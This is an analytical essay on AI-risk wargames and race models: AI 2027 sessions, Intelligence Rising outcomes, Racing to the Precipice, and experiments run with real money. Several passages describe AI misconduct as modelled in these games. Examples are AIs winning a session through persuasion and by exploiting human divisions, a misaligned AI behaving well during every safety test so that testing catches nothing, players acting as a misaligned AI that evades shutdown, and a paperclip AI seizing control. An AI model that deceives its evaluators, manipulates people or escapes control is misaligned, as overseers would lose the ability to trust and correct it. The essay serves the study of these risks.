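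It is plausible that American leadership decides the outcome, but two sessions are too few to show it. Kokotajlo thought that China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more aggressively, and a bolder player in that role might have produced a different ending. The second session also began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to recover from a poor start.

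The AIs' victory depended heavily on persuasion. Once AIs were very persuasive, though not yet superhuman, every important person needed AI advisers to keep up. The advisers could then exploit any quarrel among the humans. The player thought even an AI that followed its written rules and accepted correction could be dangerous, because people under its influence might rewrite the rules to suit it. But the player was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises.

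### Acting a mind smarter than one's own

Adler expects that a real superintelligence would have come up with better plans. Preparation can't fully solve this problem, because anyone who could work out exactly what a superintelligence would do would have to be as clever as it is, at least on that question. The person playing the AI has to choose specific actions, but is like a weak chess player who can safely predict that a grandmaster will win but not which moves the grandmaster will make.

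A person playing the AI will therefore usually be too weak, and players who win have beaten only a human with unusual goals. Designers can compensate for this in several ways, each of which changes what the game teaches.

One way to represent an AI's advantage over humans is to give its player more time. *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas*, an early sketch by Kokotajlo, proposes a role-playing game in which the players are the AI and can pause the action at any time to talk. This represents speed well, but it is harder to do in the AI 2027 exercise, where the president and the AI share the same 30-minute round. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a human should get 15 hours to plan for every half-hour the president gets, which is too long for the other players to wait. Even then, the player could produce only what a person could think of in 15 hours.

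The sketch represents better judgement with tokens that let players undo a move that went badly, as if the AI had foreseen the result and avoided the move. If each plan the players think of has a 20% chance of working, three tokens give them four attempts and raise the chance that at least one works to 59%. The tokens make the AI better at choosing among human plans, but they can't help it find a plan that no human would think of.

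It is easier to give the AI's player extra information. In Kokotajlo's sketch, the players can question the game master about the world during a pause. In a larger game, a facilitator could show the AI's player the other teams' secret orders, which would represent the AI's skill at hacking and at predicting people. Even a superintelligence might not predict a president perfectly, so seeing the orders might make the AI too good at prediction without making it any more inventive.

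A facilitator can also grant the AI powers outright. In the redesign proposed in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, the AI's players might do little at first except watch. As laboratories release better models, they gain the ability to launch cyberattacks, persuade people, and seize money, computing power or even military units. At the highest tiers they are nearly unstoppable. This rule shows how a small lead can compound, but the designer has to decide in advance what a superhuman mind can do, which is part of what players came to explore. If the powers are open-ended, a facilitator has to decide in a hurry. A commenter on the proposal who had played both The Endgame, a megagame about AI, and the AI Futures exercise said that quick rulings limited both, and wanted a simulation that responded accurately to creative strategies.

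Persuasion is an especially awkward power to give the AI. If the AI's player has to persuade the president's player, the AI is only as persuasive as the person playing it. If the facilitator rules that the speech worked, the president's player must obey an argument that convinced no one. Players then learn that the designer believes in superhuman persuasion, but not what it would be like to face it.

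Several people playing the AI can divide up the work and check one another's ideas. The Endgame put three players on the AI's team, and a reader of the design notes suggested letting an online audience play the AI. But in 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked chess player, beat more than 50,000 people who voted online on each move. A crowd can explore many more options than one person, but its members argue, leak plans and change their minds, whereas copies of one AI might share a single goal.

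Some disagreement among AIs may be realistic, however. In the session that the AIs won, the person playing them controlled systems whose instructions often conflicted. One reader expected future AIs to have thousands or millions of separate goals and thought a handful was too few. A participant replied that in the game the five biggest groups of AIs controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. On that assumption, one person can represent most of the AIs' influence by playing those five groups.

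In Kokotajlo's other design, a proposed modification of the computer strategy game *StarCraft*, a human plays the AI. Players of similar skill would fight one another, and any of them could build a supercomputer that brings in a stronger player from the online rankings. The AI only has to be better than its opponents, so nobody needs to work out what a superintelligence would do. Beginners would experience being outplayed without anyone pretending. However, the stronger player is still human and can't invent a weapon that *StarCraft* lacks. A reader also worried that people wouldn't enjoy facing a smarter opponent because they would lose.

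### Letting an AI play the AI

A language model avoids some of these problems. It works faster than a person and has read far more, and a newer model can replace it without any change to the rules. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* proposes an online version in which language models could play the other characters, so that millions of people could take part without a facilitator. In *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model each run the company that developed them, but a company is a much more familiar role than a superintelligence with secret goals.

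People who run wargames disagree about how far to trust AI players. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) says AI can play a decent opposing side. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. The failures Matlin lists include "role collapse" and "failure of strategic imagination". Either would make a model bad at playing a rogue AI, which has to stick to hidden goals and surprise everyone.

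Even a good performance by a model is hard to interpret. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and they say the source of AI escalation is still unknown. If a model playing a rogue AI starts a war, the human players can't easily tell whether it has found a good strategy or is imitating the many stories in which rogue AIs start wars.

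### Players as the AI

In *Universal Paperclips* (2017), a browser game by Frank Lantz, the player is an AI that makes paperclips. It starts by making one per click and selling them, then buys machines. It gains computing power as people come to trust it, and it can earn more trust by curing cancer. Later it releases hypnotic drones, takes over, and turns the Earth and eventually the universe into paperclips. The benefit and the danger come from the same source, as in the *Civilization* modification, but here the player sees the cure as a step towards more paperclips.

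The game also doesn't require players to devise superhuman plans. The player presses a button to release the drones and never has to explain how to hypnotise humanity. But the humans hardly matter. They can't switch the AI off, so players learn why an AI might try to take over but not how difficult it would be.

The Treacherous Turn is a tabletop role-playing game in which the players together act as a misaligned AI in the modern world, while the game master controls the humans who oppose them (Kokotajlo, 2023, *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*). In the original sketch, Kokotajlo hoped that such a game would end the belief that people can always pull the plug. Players may well find several ways to avoid being shut down, but a game master who wants everyone to have fun has a reason to let their plans succeed, so a win is weak evidence that the plans would work in reality.

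### Hidden goals and hidden strength

The humans in a game have to decide whether to trust the AI only when its goals are secret. Otherwise, they can simply unite against an AI they all know is misaligned, or hand their problems to one they all know is safe. When the goals are secret, it makes a big difference whether a person knows them or dice determine them.

In a hypothetical game, half of all AIs are misaligned, and a safety test catches 60% of the misaligned ones without ever raising a false alarm. Out of 100 AIs, the 50 safe ones and 20 of the misaligned ones pass, so an AI that passes has a 29% chance of being misaligned. Passing a second, independent test that works equally well lowers the chance to 14%. These figures hold if a die roll hidden under a cup represents the AI, and players can become more confident by running as many independent tests as their resources allow. But a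 person playing a misaligned AI can behave well during every test. If the tests then catch nothing, the chance stays at 50% no matter how many the AI passes.

Similarly, in the session that the AIs won, the American laboratories tested their AI but missed its misalignment, because they mainly looked for outrageous acts that it would not have committed anyway. The AI wanted power but observed some ethical limits. It also partly wanted to follow its written rules, which told it to obey its operators' instructions, so during a power struggle inside a laboratory it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. Players who had asked only whether the AI was aligned would not have considered whom it would obey.

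In the *StarCraft* design, only the newly summoned player knows whether they are loyal to their summoner. Building more alignment research centres beforehand makes the newcomer more likely to be loyal. A loyal newcomer wins if their summoner wins, while a disloyal one wins only if everyone else loses. The summoner can surround the newcomer's supercomputer with tanks and refuse to give them any worker units, but a newcomer with no workers is much less help in the war. This helps players understand why a company might loosen its controls on an AI that it doesn't fully trust.

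Players should probably know the range of goals the AI might have, but not which one it drew. The AI 2027 exercise includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. Without the aligned ones, suspicion would always be right, and players would learn to distrust the AI from the rules rather than from its behavior. Many will arrive suspicious anyway because they signed up for an exercise about dangerous AI, and real officials may not share that suspicion.

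*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes keeping the AI's current abilities private because people fear that a misaligned superintelligence would "sneak up on us". Like a hidden limit on a risk counter, this secrecy makes the humans act without knowing how much time they have left. It may also make the AI's player look like a cheat, so a facilitator can record the AI's abilities each round and show the record in the debrief.

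Players in The Endgame's playtest were confused even about whether the team called "The AI" was a superintelligent machine or a group of people misusing powerful AI models. The difference affects almost every decision. Police can arrest hackers, and a company can cut off their access, but the threat of prison wouldn't deter a machine with its own goals, which may also have copied itself elsewhere. The designer who wrote up the test would leave human misuse to the players representing the public and have the AI's team play only the machine. A designer could also keep the uncertainty on purpose, since officials in a real crisis might face it too. The facilitator and the AI's team would then need to know the answer from the start, and the other players would need some way to investigate it.

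## How games produce a race

A game can push players into building a dangerous AI just by making them rivals, even if nobody plays the AI. This takes only a few rules. Suppose two laboratories each secretly choose to be cautious or bold. A cautious laboratory adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and a bold one adds 10. If the world survives, the bolder laboratory gets 100 points, or each gets 50 if they made the same choice. If the world ends, both get nothing.

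| Average score of a laboratory that is | if its rival is cautious | if its rival is bold |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | 48 | 0 |
| bold | 88 | 40 |

The 88 is 100 points multiplied by an 88% chance of survival. Boldness scores higher whatever the rival does, so two players who think only of their own scores will both be bold. The total risk then rises from 4% to 20%, and each player can expect 40 points instead of the 48 if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

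Making boldness more dangerous does little to encourage caution. If a bold laboratory added 49 points of risk instead of 10, boldness would still score 49 to caution's 48 against a cautious rival, and 1 to 0 against a bold one. If both laboratories were bold, the world would have a 2% chance of surviving. A laboratory with a cautious rival does better to be cautious too only if boldness adds more than 50 points. People who disagree about the size of the risk may therefore disagree about what kind of game the real race is. The post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

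The mini-game also gives a laboratory the same score for losing the race as for dying with everyone else, though few people would see the two as equal. Suppose instead that each laboratory values a rival's safe success at 90% of its own, and that a tie gives each an even chance of winning. Against a cautious rival, caution then scores 91 and boldness 88. Against a bold rival, caution scores 79 and boldness 76. The incentive to race disappears without any change to the technology. Caution becomes the better choice once a laboratory values a rival's safe success at more than five sixths of its own, or about 83%.

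### *Racing to the Precipice*

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this kind of race into a general model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

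The race also depends on the maximum capability, *μ*, and on enmity, *e*. When *μ* is large, skill decides most races and cutting safety gains a team little. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI, and at 1, as in the mini-game, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. When nobody knows anyone's capability, this is easy to work out. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and that win is now slightly less safe. The gain and the loss balance when

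*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

with a maximum of 1. More enmity or more teams means less safety, and a greater role for skill means more.

The surprising result concerns what teams know. Putting numbers into the formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster, with enmity of 1 or 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2 or 0.5:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
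|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters a lot, lower enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill matters little, high enmity | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Skill matters little, lower enmity | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's strength, because each has to set its safety for an average race. When teams know only their own strength, weak teams cut safety to compensate, so the danger comes when even the best team is weak. When every team knows every team's strength, the danger comes from a close second, because the leader cuts its safety just far enough that the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own further. More knowledge doesn't always add risk, since in the bottom row teams are safer knowing about each other than only about themselves.

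Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With high enmity, a maximum capability of 2 and no knowledge, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60%.

This means that a game may encourage recklessness by including a track that shows every laboratory's progress. The model also seems to count against openness between real rivals, but it deals with what they know about each other's capability. Inspectors who reported only how careful each laboratory was being would give its rivals a different kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and that trust would reduce enmity.

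The model leaves a lot out, including negotiation between teams and any change to a team's safety level after its first choice. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer economic model that includes budgets and market size. In this model, firms in a market above a critical size race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. Larger budgets always bring the technology sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

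### Race to AGI

A board game can make players feel this pressure through its economy. *Race to AGI* (Abecassis, 2024) describes a prototype in which players run American AI laboratories and compete for prestige and income. David Abecassis made it as the final project for a course on AI governance and wanted players to feel the pressures that laboratories face. In the real race, as the project describes it, better products bring revenue and prestige, which attract investment and talent and give a laboratory more influence over regulation. Laboratories then struggle to find time and money to keep their AI under control and protect it from thieves.

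The players face three dangers: foreign rivals may overtake them, the US government may take control of their work, or an unaligned AI may escape. The foreign rivals make this race much harder to stop than the one in the mini-game. Two cautious laboratories in the mini-game can expect 48 points each, but American laboratories that all slow down in Race to AGI may lose to a competitor that no player controls and that can't sign an agreement. A designer who includes such a competitor has largely decided that a pause among the players won't work.

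Abecassis took inspiration from Daybreak, a board game in which governments work together against climate change and have no rival governments to beat. Abecassis's game has similar aims, but its players face competitors as well as a common problem.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, players control the foreign competitor. The standard game has four teams. Two play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies, usually an American one such as Alphabet or Microsoft and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that most of the evidence comes from.

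Each turn represents about two years. The teams talk, and then all commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out the results of all the moves together. Each team gets two policy actions per turn, which can be anything its members think of. Tencent might recruit researchers through its popular video games, while China sends hackers into Alphabet. A government that uses its two actions on an election and a trade dispute has none left that turn for AI safety.

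Teams also divide their research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries must come before others. In the online version, the tree has two lanes, one for language and modelling the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex surroundings. The fourth and last level is radically transformative AI, the designers' term for AI that would change daily life as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be a single system pursuing goals or a broad set of AI services. In an earlier version that Avin and colleagues describe, a team rolled one die for each unit of AI talent it put into a project, so teams competed for talent as well as for discoveries.

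Each team also has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power, which roughly mean influence, military force and hacking ability. The facilitator uses these four numbers to decide the outcomes of policy actions. Teams can keep their actions or research secret, in which case the facilitator resolves them privately. New AI products bring predefined "concerns", such as misinformation, which lower global stability unless someone deals with them.

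Each team has its own victory conditions, but everyone can also lose together. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, it rolls dice to determine whether the AI is safe. Researching the safety technologies on the tree improves the odds, though facilitators differed somewhat in how they judged an AI's safety. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If three teams each deploy a system that is 80% likely to be safe, the chance that all three systems are safe is only 51%.

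### What happened in 43 games

Between September 2020 and July 2024, three facilitators ran 43 games of this version, totaling almost 200 hours of play. To find out what the facilitators had learned, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had Alexander Saeri, a researcher who was not a facilitator, lead a structured exercise. Each facilitator reread their notes, then wrote separate answers to three agreed questions, including one about recurring storylines and strategies. The facilitators then sorted the answers into groups together.

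Five games, with 20 to 60 people in each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously. The other 38 were for existing groups, such as AI companies, think tanks and university courses, and usually had 8 to 12 players. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Most games took place in Britain or the United States, or online.

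The facilitators found twelve groups of patterns, which together describe a fairly typical game. Companies start by hiring researchers and buying computing power. If all research is public, a race between them almost always develops, as *Racing to the Precipice* would suggest. The companies tell governments how important safety is but spend most of their research capacity on making AI more capable. Government teams react to problems that have already appeared, and some are still working on misinformation and data rules when the companies are close to automating much of the economy. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and has often fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

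By the middle of the game, the teams have usually formed an American and a Chinese bloc. The players of China and its company often sit together for most of their turns, though nobody has told them to. American companies bargain harder with their government and deceive it more often. In quite a few games, these companies agree to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources. An American presidential election takes place every second turn, and a change of party can undo agreements with other countries. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that race conditions in the game were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States".

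In about a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly because of its chip factories. These moves damaged trust and slowed AI development but didn't stop it. Hacking mattered more than these moves did. Teams that had done well all game often discovered near the end that somebody had stolen their research because they hadn't secured their systems. Hacking ability also seemed more destabilising than military strength, perhaps because teams could build it up in secret.

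The last turns are the most dangerous. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. The facilitators think this happened because a state with no guarantee of its future independence sees a rival's AI as a threat to its existence. In the model, this corresponds to enmity close to 1. Strong safety work sometimes made no difference because a war started first.

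Players representing China tended to put more effort into safety than the other teams. Most of the players were European or American, so this is better evidence of how Europeans and Americans imagine a Chinese government than of how the real one would act. The facilitators also noticed that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

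The study gives few exact counts. The facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory and some client reports for the rest. They had also helped design the game and decided the outcomes of players' actions. Their account is therefore much better evidence of what these rules can produce than of how often they produce it.

### The delay that no team chose

In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the choice to wait. Imminent safety concerns never led a team to wait. Ignorance probably doesn't explain this, because many of these players already knew the arguments about AI risk and some worked on it professionally.

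Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that games often went better when players paused AI development before anyone had reached the last level of the tree. The pause gave players time to check that their AI was safe, and it often prevented a catastrophe. The facilitators add that this much caution is perhaps less realistic.

Both findings can be true because the two choices come at different points in the game. During an early pause, nobody has a finished system, so nobody gives up a certain victory. A team at the end has a finished system and a rival close behind. Suppose its AI has a 60% chance of being safe, and one more turn of safety work would raise that to 80%. If the team cares only about winning, waiting makes sense only when the chance of a rival finishing first is below 25%. With a rival bloc planning a cyberattack, few teams would put the chance that low.

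Players also know roughly when the session will end, which can make them less cautious. Suppose the two laboratories in the mini-game play it repeatedly, keep the points they have already earned, and have a 90% chance of another round after each one the world survives. If both stay cautious, each can expect about 353 points. A laboratory that is bold from the start can expect only about 201 if its rival responds by being bold in every later round. But in a round that both know to be the last, boldness is again the better choice, because the rival has no chance to respond. If both expect boldness in the last round, they also have less reason for caution in the one before.

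Some teams may have wanted to see the dice roll after a long afternoon. A facilitator could easily test these explanations by telling half the groups that the game will continue for two turns after the first deployment, then checking whether more teams in those groups choose to wait.

It is also hard to know how much the early pauses helped, because players who agree to pause are probably more cooperative to begin with and might have done well anyway. Avin and colleagues noticed in the earlier version that players reached agreements more easily when they were inclined to help one another, when cooperation started early, or when a major accident or a dangerous project gave everyone a common threat. But in almost all those games, players kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced technology, even when earlier advances had caused trouble.

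### Experiments with real money

Players lose nothing when the world ends in an exercise. Economists and psychologists have studied similar choices with real money at stake, though mostly in games about climate change. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published what they called a collective-risk experiment. Each student in a group of six received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they risked losing it all.

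In a group that shared the cost equally, each student would pay €20 and keep €20. If nobody paid anything and the risk of loss was 90%, each student would keep €4 on average, so paying was better. Even at that risk, only half the groups reached the target, and hardly any did when the risk was 50% or 10%.

Later experiments made the target uncertain. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports that a known threshold for catastrophe turns the problem into a coordination game, in which people will do their share if they expect others to. When people don't know where the threshold is, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not have this effect. In a follow-up experiment with groups of ten, 80% of groups avoided catastrophe when they knew they needed 150 contributions. When they knew only that the threshold was between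 145 and 155, 40% succeeded, and with a range of 140 to 160, none did.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a warning halfway through a game could help groups reach the threshold. In the study, 240 people in Australia played Milinski's game, each starting with $40. Groups that missed the threshold lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups learned that the true range was narrower.

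| What the group knew | Average total paid | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $84 to $156, from round six | $109 | 40% |
| $108 to $132, from round six | $124 | 70% |

Only the narrow range helped because it was the only one in which a selfish player could gain by paying more. A player with $20 left, in a group that has already paid $120 (the midpoint of every range), can expect to take home $11 on average. Paying another $2 makes catastrophe slightly less likely for everyone, but it changes that player's average to $10.04 with the widest range, $10.35 with the middle range and $11.25 with the narrowest.

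The narrow warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups per condition, the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups given the narrow warning paid the $132, or $22 per player, that would have guaranteed their safety.

Hiding the limit on a risk counter makes an AI game more realistic, but these experiments suggest that it also makes players less likely to cooperate. A designer who hides the limit should expect more catastrophes and shouldn't blame them all on the players' personalities.

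In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) offered a prize for being first, which none of the climate groups had. They recruited people online, and 340 completed the experiment, playing in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the company in front won 100 units of the game's currency, and a tie split the prize.

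Unsafe choices gave the winner a chance of losing everything it had earned. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, and applied only to a winner who had chosen unsafe development every time. People didn't play more safely at 90% than at 60%, though the researchers had predicted they would. People's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices either.

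The scoring may help explain the first result, because a small lead was worth a great deal at every level of risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe development end with 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% version, that choice adds only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the player can expect about 99 units.

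The rival's behaviour did predict unsafe choices. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. In the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead was associated with safer play when both players had just chosen safe development, but this was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they say the results don't establish cause and effect.

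The catastrophe in this experiment also hit only the winner, so a player who lost the race was safe. The climate games had a shared disaster but no prize for coming first. An AI race has both a prize and a shared disaster, and an experiment that combined them would be a much better test of what players do in Intelligence Rising.

### Rules that let players escape

Players in these games race because the winner gets nearly everything, they move without seeing one another's choices, and nobody can enforce a promise. A designer could change each of these rules, and the mini-game shows what the effects would be.

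The simplest way to discourage racing is to share the prize. If the bolder laboratory gets 54 points and the other 46, caution is narrowly the better choice, whether the rival is bold or cautious. With a split of 60 to 40, boldness is still better. The winner therefore has to give away almost half, which is a lot to ask of a company or a government. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising similarly concluded from watching the endgames that a good ending often requires an agreement that each side will keep its independence and values, whoever builds the AI first. Such a promise reduces enmity, but the winner could break it later, when nobody has the power to object.

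Verification deters laboratories from breaking promises if those caught are penalized. Suppose two laboratories promise to be cautious, and inspectors sometimes catch one that cheats. If the cheat only has to return to being cautious, it loses nothing by cheating, so cheating is still worth trying. If it loses its claim to the prize, cheating is no longer worthwhile once inspectors catch at least 46% of cheats. Public anger could be another penalty.

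Intelligence Rising has an optional rule for cheating on treaties. After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder the more work the players have put into verification. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or build the AI jointly, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually cheated. Agreements drafted in a hurry at the end often collapsed into conflict within minutes. Agreements had the best prospects when teams spent years of game time building trust and then signed a treaty with strict verification. The rule rewards players who start early, and leaving it out makes treaties look either useless or unrealistically reliable.

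Pooling safety work does less to stop a race, but it makes the race less deadly. If shared research cut the risk each bold laboratory adds from 10 percentage points to 4, both laboratories would still be bold, but the total risk would fall from 20% to 8%. The facilitators saw that some teams would contribute much less than others, but came to think pooling was worthwhile anyway. Pooling has to start early, because a team can't always adapt another team's safety methods to its own system in the last turn.

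A binding deal solves the mini-game. Suppose each laboratory can sign a contract that forces both to be cautious, but takes effect only if both sign. A laboratory risks nothing by signing, because it remains free to be bold if the other doesn't sign. If both sign, each expects 48 points instead of 40. However, somebody has to enforce the contract. A facilitator can do so by announcing that the teams can't break it, but no such authority exists above the United States and China.

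Within one country, a government can play that role. In Intelligence Rising, cooperation usually came from governments, through nationalisation in China or a partnership between the American government and its companies. This tied each company more closely to its own country's bloc, but the two blocs often kept competing. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation and ways of making binding commitments can help under some conditions. A game that allows mergers should also make players negotiate who will control the merged laboratory, because if only one AI project remains, who controls it may matter more than who was ahead.

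## How public support enters the game

A government can force its companies to be careful only if its public will accept the sacrifices. In most AI games, players act as governments and companies, so designers have to represent the public some other way. Public support can be a resource that leaders use or a constraint that can block or remove them, or the public can be an actor with its own aims. The choice affects whether players see the public as something to manage or as people who might be right.

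### Soft power and elections

In Intelligence Rising, public support is mostly a resource. It is part of soft power, the score for influence. According to the slides *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, teams can use soft power to shape narratives, attract researchers, influence world events and develop legislation. AI can also increase soft power. A team with the first level of language technology can develop "Automated Propaganda", which adds a point. Under the rules on these slides, a team can win by having 3 points more soft power than anyone else for a full turn.

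A point of public support gained through propaganda counts the same as one gained through a popular law. Players therefore learn that support is useful and that technology can manufacture it, but not whether the people being influenced would object.

The American elections in the same game constrain the president, who may spend years of game time building a treaty and then lose office to a successor who abandons it. But no team plays the voters, so players can't ask them why they changed their minds.

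Everyone also loses if global stability reaches zero. An early version of the game had a similar measure called "world chaos", which covered harmful side effects of AI, such as hype about AI distracting governments from inequality or climate change. Public anger can lower a stability score, but so can a war, and a single number doesn't show players which problem they have.

The earlier free-form games had more room for the public. Avin and colleagues tried out roles in advocacy groups, and their players' stories included unemployment, unrest, new social movements and the redistribution of wealth from AI. The later eight-player version had only presidents, defence ministers, chief executives and heads of laboratories. That is a reasonable cast for a game about who holds power now, but no role represents people outside government and industry.

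### The Endgame

In D. Scott Phoenix's megagame The Endgame, the public was a team. Other teams included OpenAI, the American and Chinese governments, the AI itself, and "Capital", which stood for investors. About 40 people tested the game in Berkeley in 2026, while Phoenix was preparing to present it to AI executives at a conference. Over three rounds, players announced actions and made deals, and the game master decided what happened. Teams had no budgets and no fixed limit on what they could do in a turn. For example, OpenAI's players could release a new model by declaring that they had.

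This made the game quick to teach. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a participant said the game lasted an hour and a half, compared with more than six hours for an AI Futures exercise, and thought they had perhaps learned about as much. That is one person's impression, but a short game is much easier to fit into an executive's day.

The three players representing the public fared badly. They spent two rounds grumbling and worrying, then attempted some sort of coup against the American government, which was unresolved when the game ended. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* blames the game's structure, which had companies, governments, investors and citizens take the same kinds of action in the same amount of time. An earlier version had included the European Union, whose players found little to do.

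A company team's obvious first move is to release a model. The public's usual moves are voting, striking and refusing to buy things, which work only when many people act together. Three players at a table can announce that millions have gone on strike, but they can't experience how hard it is to organise a strike, and nobody else can see how many people really agree. A coup at least forces the other teams to respond. The coup attempt probably shows more about how players act after being ignored for two rounds than about what citizens would do about AI.

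### Spectators, movement leaders and reporters

The review's main proposal is to have many spectators play the public. They could vote in elections, control small amounts of money, start AI companies or join violent anti-AI groups. Governments and companies would have to keep them reasonably happy. Spectators can also disagree with each other, which matters because a president usually has to deal with a divided country.

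Spectators at such an event may not represent the public. According to the review, many players will probably work in AI safety, and their friends in the audience would probably be unusually worried about AI too. A facilitator could give each spectator a card with an occupation, a political party and a main concern, in proportions taken from polls. This would make the audience more representative, though spectators might still struggle to argue for views they don't hold.

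Another proposal gives individual players the roles of labour, human rights or anti-AI leaders, each with power over a group of citizens. This needs far fewer people and gives companies somebody to negotiate with. If followers can't leave, though, they are just another resource, so the rules should make a labour leader lose members for accepting a company's money in return for silence.

The review also suggests a media role, borrowed from the megagame *Watch the Skies!*, in which one player runs a global news network and writes hourly briefs based on interviews with the others. Players then learn about events from a person instead of a scoreboard, and that person can be misled or persuaded to hold a story. This would work well with a crowd of spectators, because they can punish a company only for what they hear about.

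### A penalty for boldness

The game of two laboratories shows how public anger can affect a race. Without public anger, both laboratories choose to be bold, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. Now suppose the public takes 60 points from a bold laboratory, whether or not the world survives. The penalty might represent lost customers or a cancelled government contract.

| Average score of a laboratory that is | if its rival is cautious | if its rival is bold |
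|---|---|---|
| cautious | 48 | 0 |
| bold, without the penalty | 88 | 40 |
| bold, with the penalty | 28 | −20 |

If both laboratories face the penalty, caution scores higher whatever the rival does, so both are cautious. Each can then expect 48 points, and the total risk falls to 4%.

Milder public anger would not make the laboratories cautious. Boldness is worth 40 points more than caution in both columns, so the penalty has to exceed 40. If it were 30, both laboratories would still be bold and the risk would still be 20%, but each would expect 10 points instead of 40.

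A penalty of 60 also works only if the public learns of a laboratory's boldness more than two thirds of the time. If the public finds out only half the time, the average penalty is 30, and the race goes on. The chance of discovery could rise if a player runs the news and fall if a company keeps its research secret.

If only one laboratory faces the penalty, it stays cautious and scores 0, while its rival is bold and has an expected score of 88. The total risk is 12%, compared with 4% when both face the penalty and 20% when neither does. Restraint by one laboratory therefore reduces the risk half as much as restraint by both. Only the restrained laboratory loses points, scoring 40 fewer than when neither faces the penalty, while its rival gains 48.

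Somebody who cares only about survival should want the penalty even if the rival country's public does nothing, but somebody who also wants their own country to win may not. The laboratories' threshold applies to citizens too. If the rival will be bold anyway, citizens should restrain their laboratory only if they value the rival's safe success more than five sixths as much as their own. A public that distrusts the rival as much as its companies do therefore has no reason to hold those companies back.

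National pride makes restraint even harder. If the country's admiration raises the winner's prize from 100 points to 150, boldness earns 60 points more than caution, and the penalty of 60 only just cancels that advantage. To favor caution, the penalty has to exceed 40% of the prize. So in a game where AI becomes more valuable each turn, the public has to become angrier each turn or its influence will fade.

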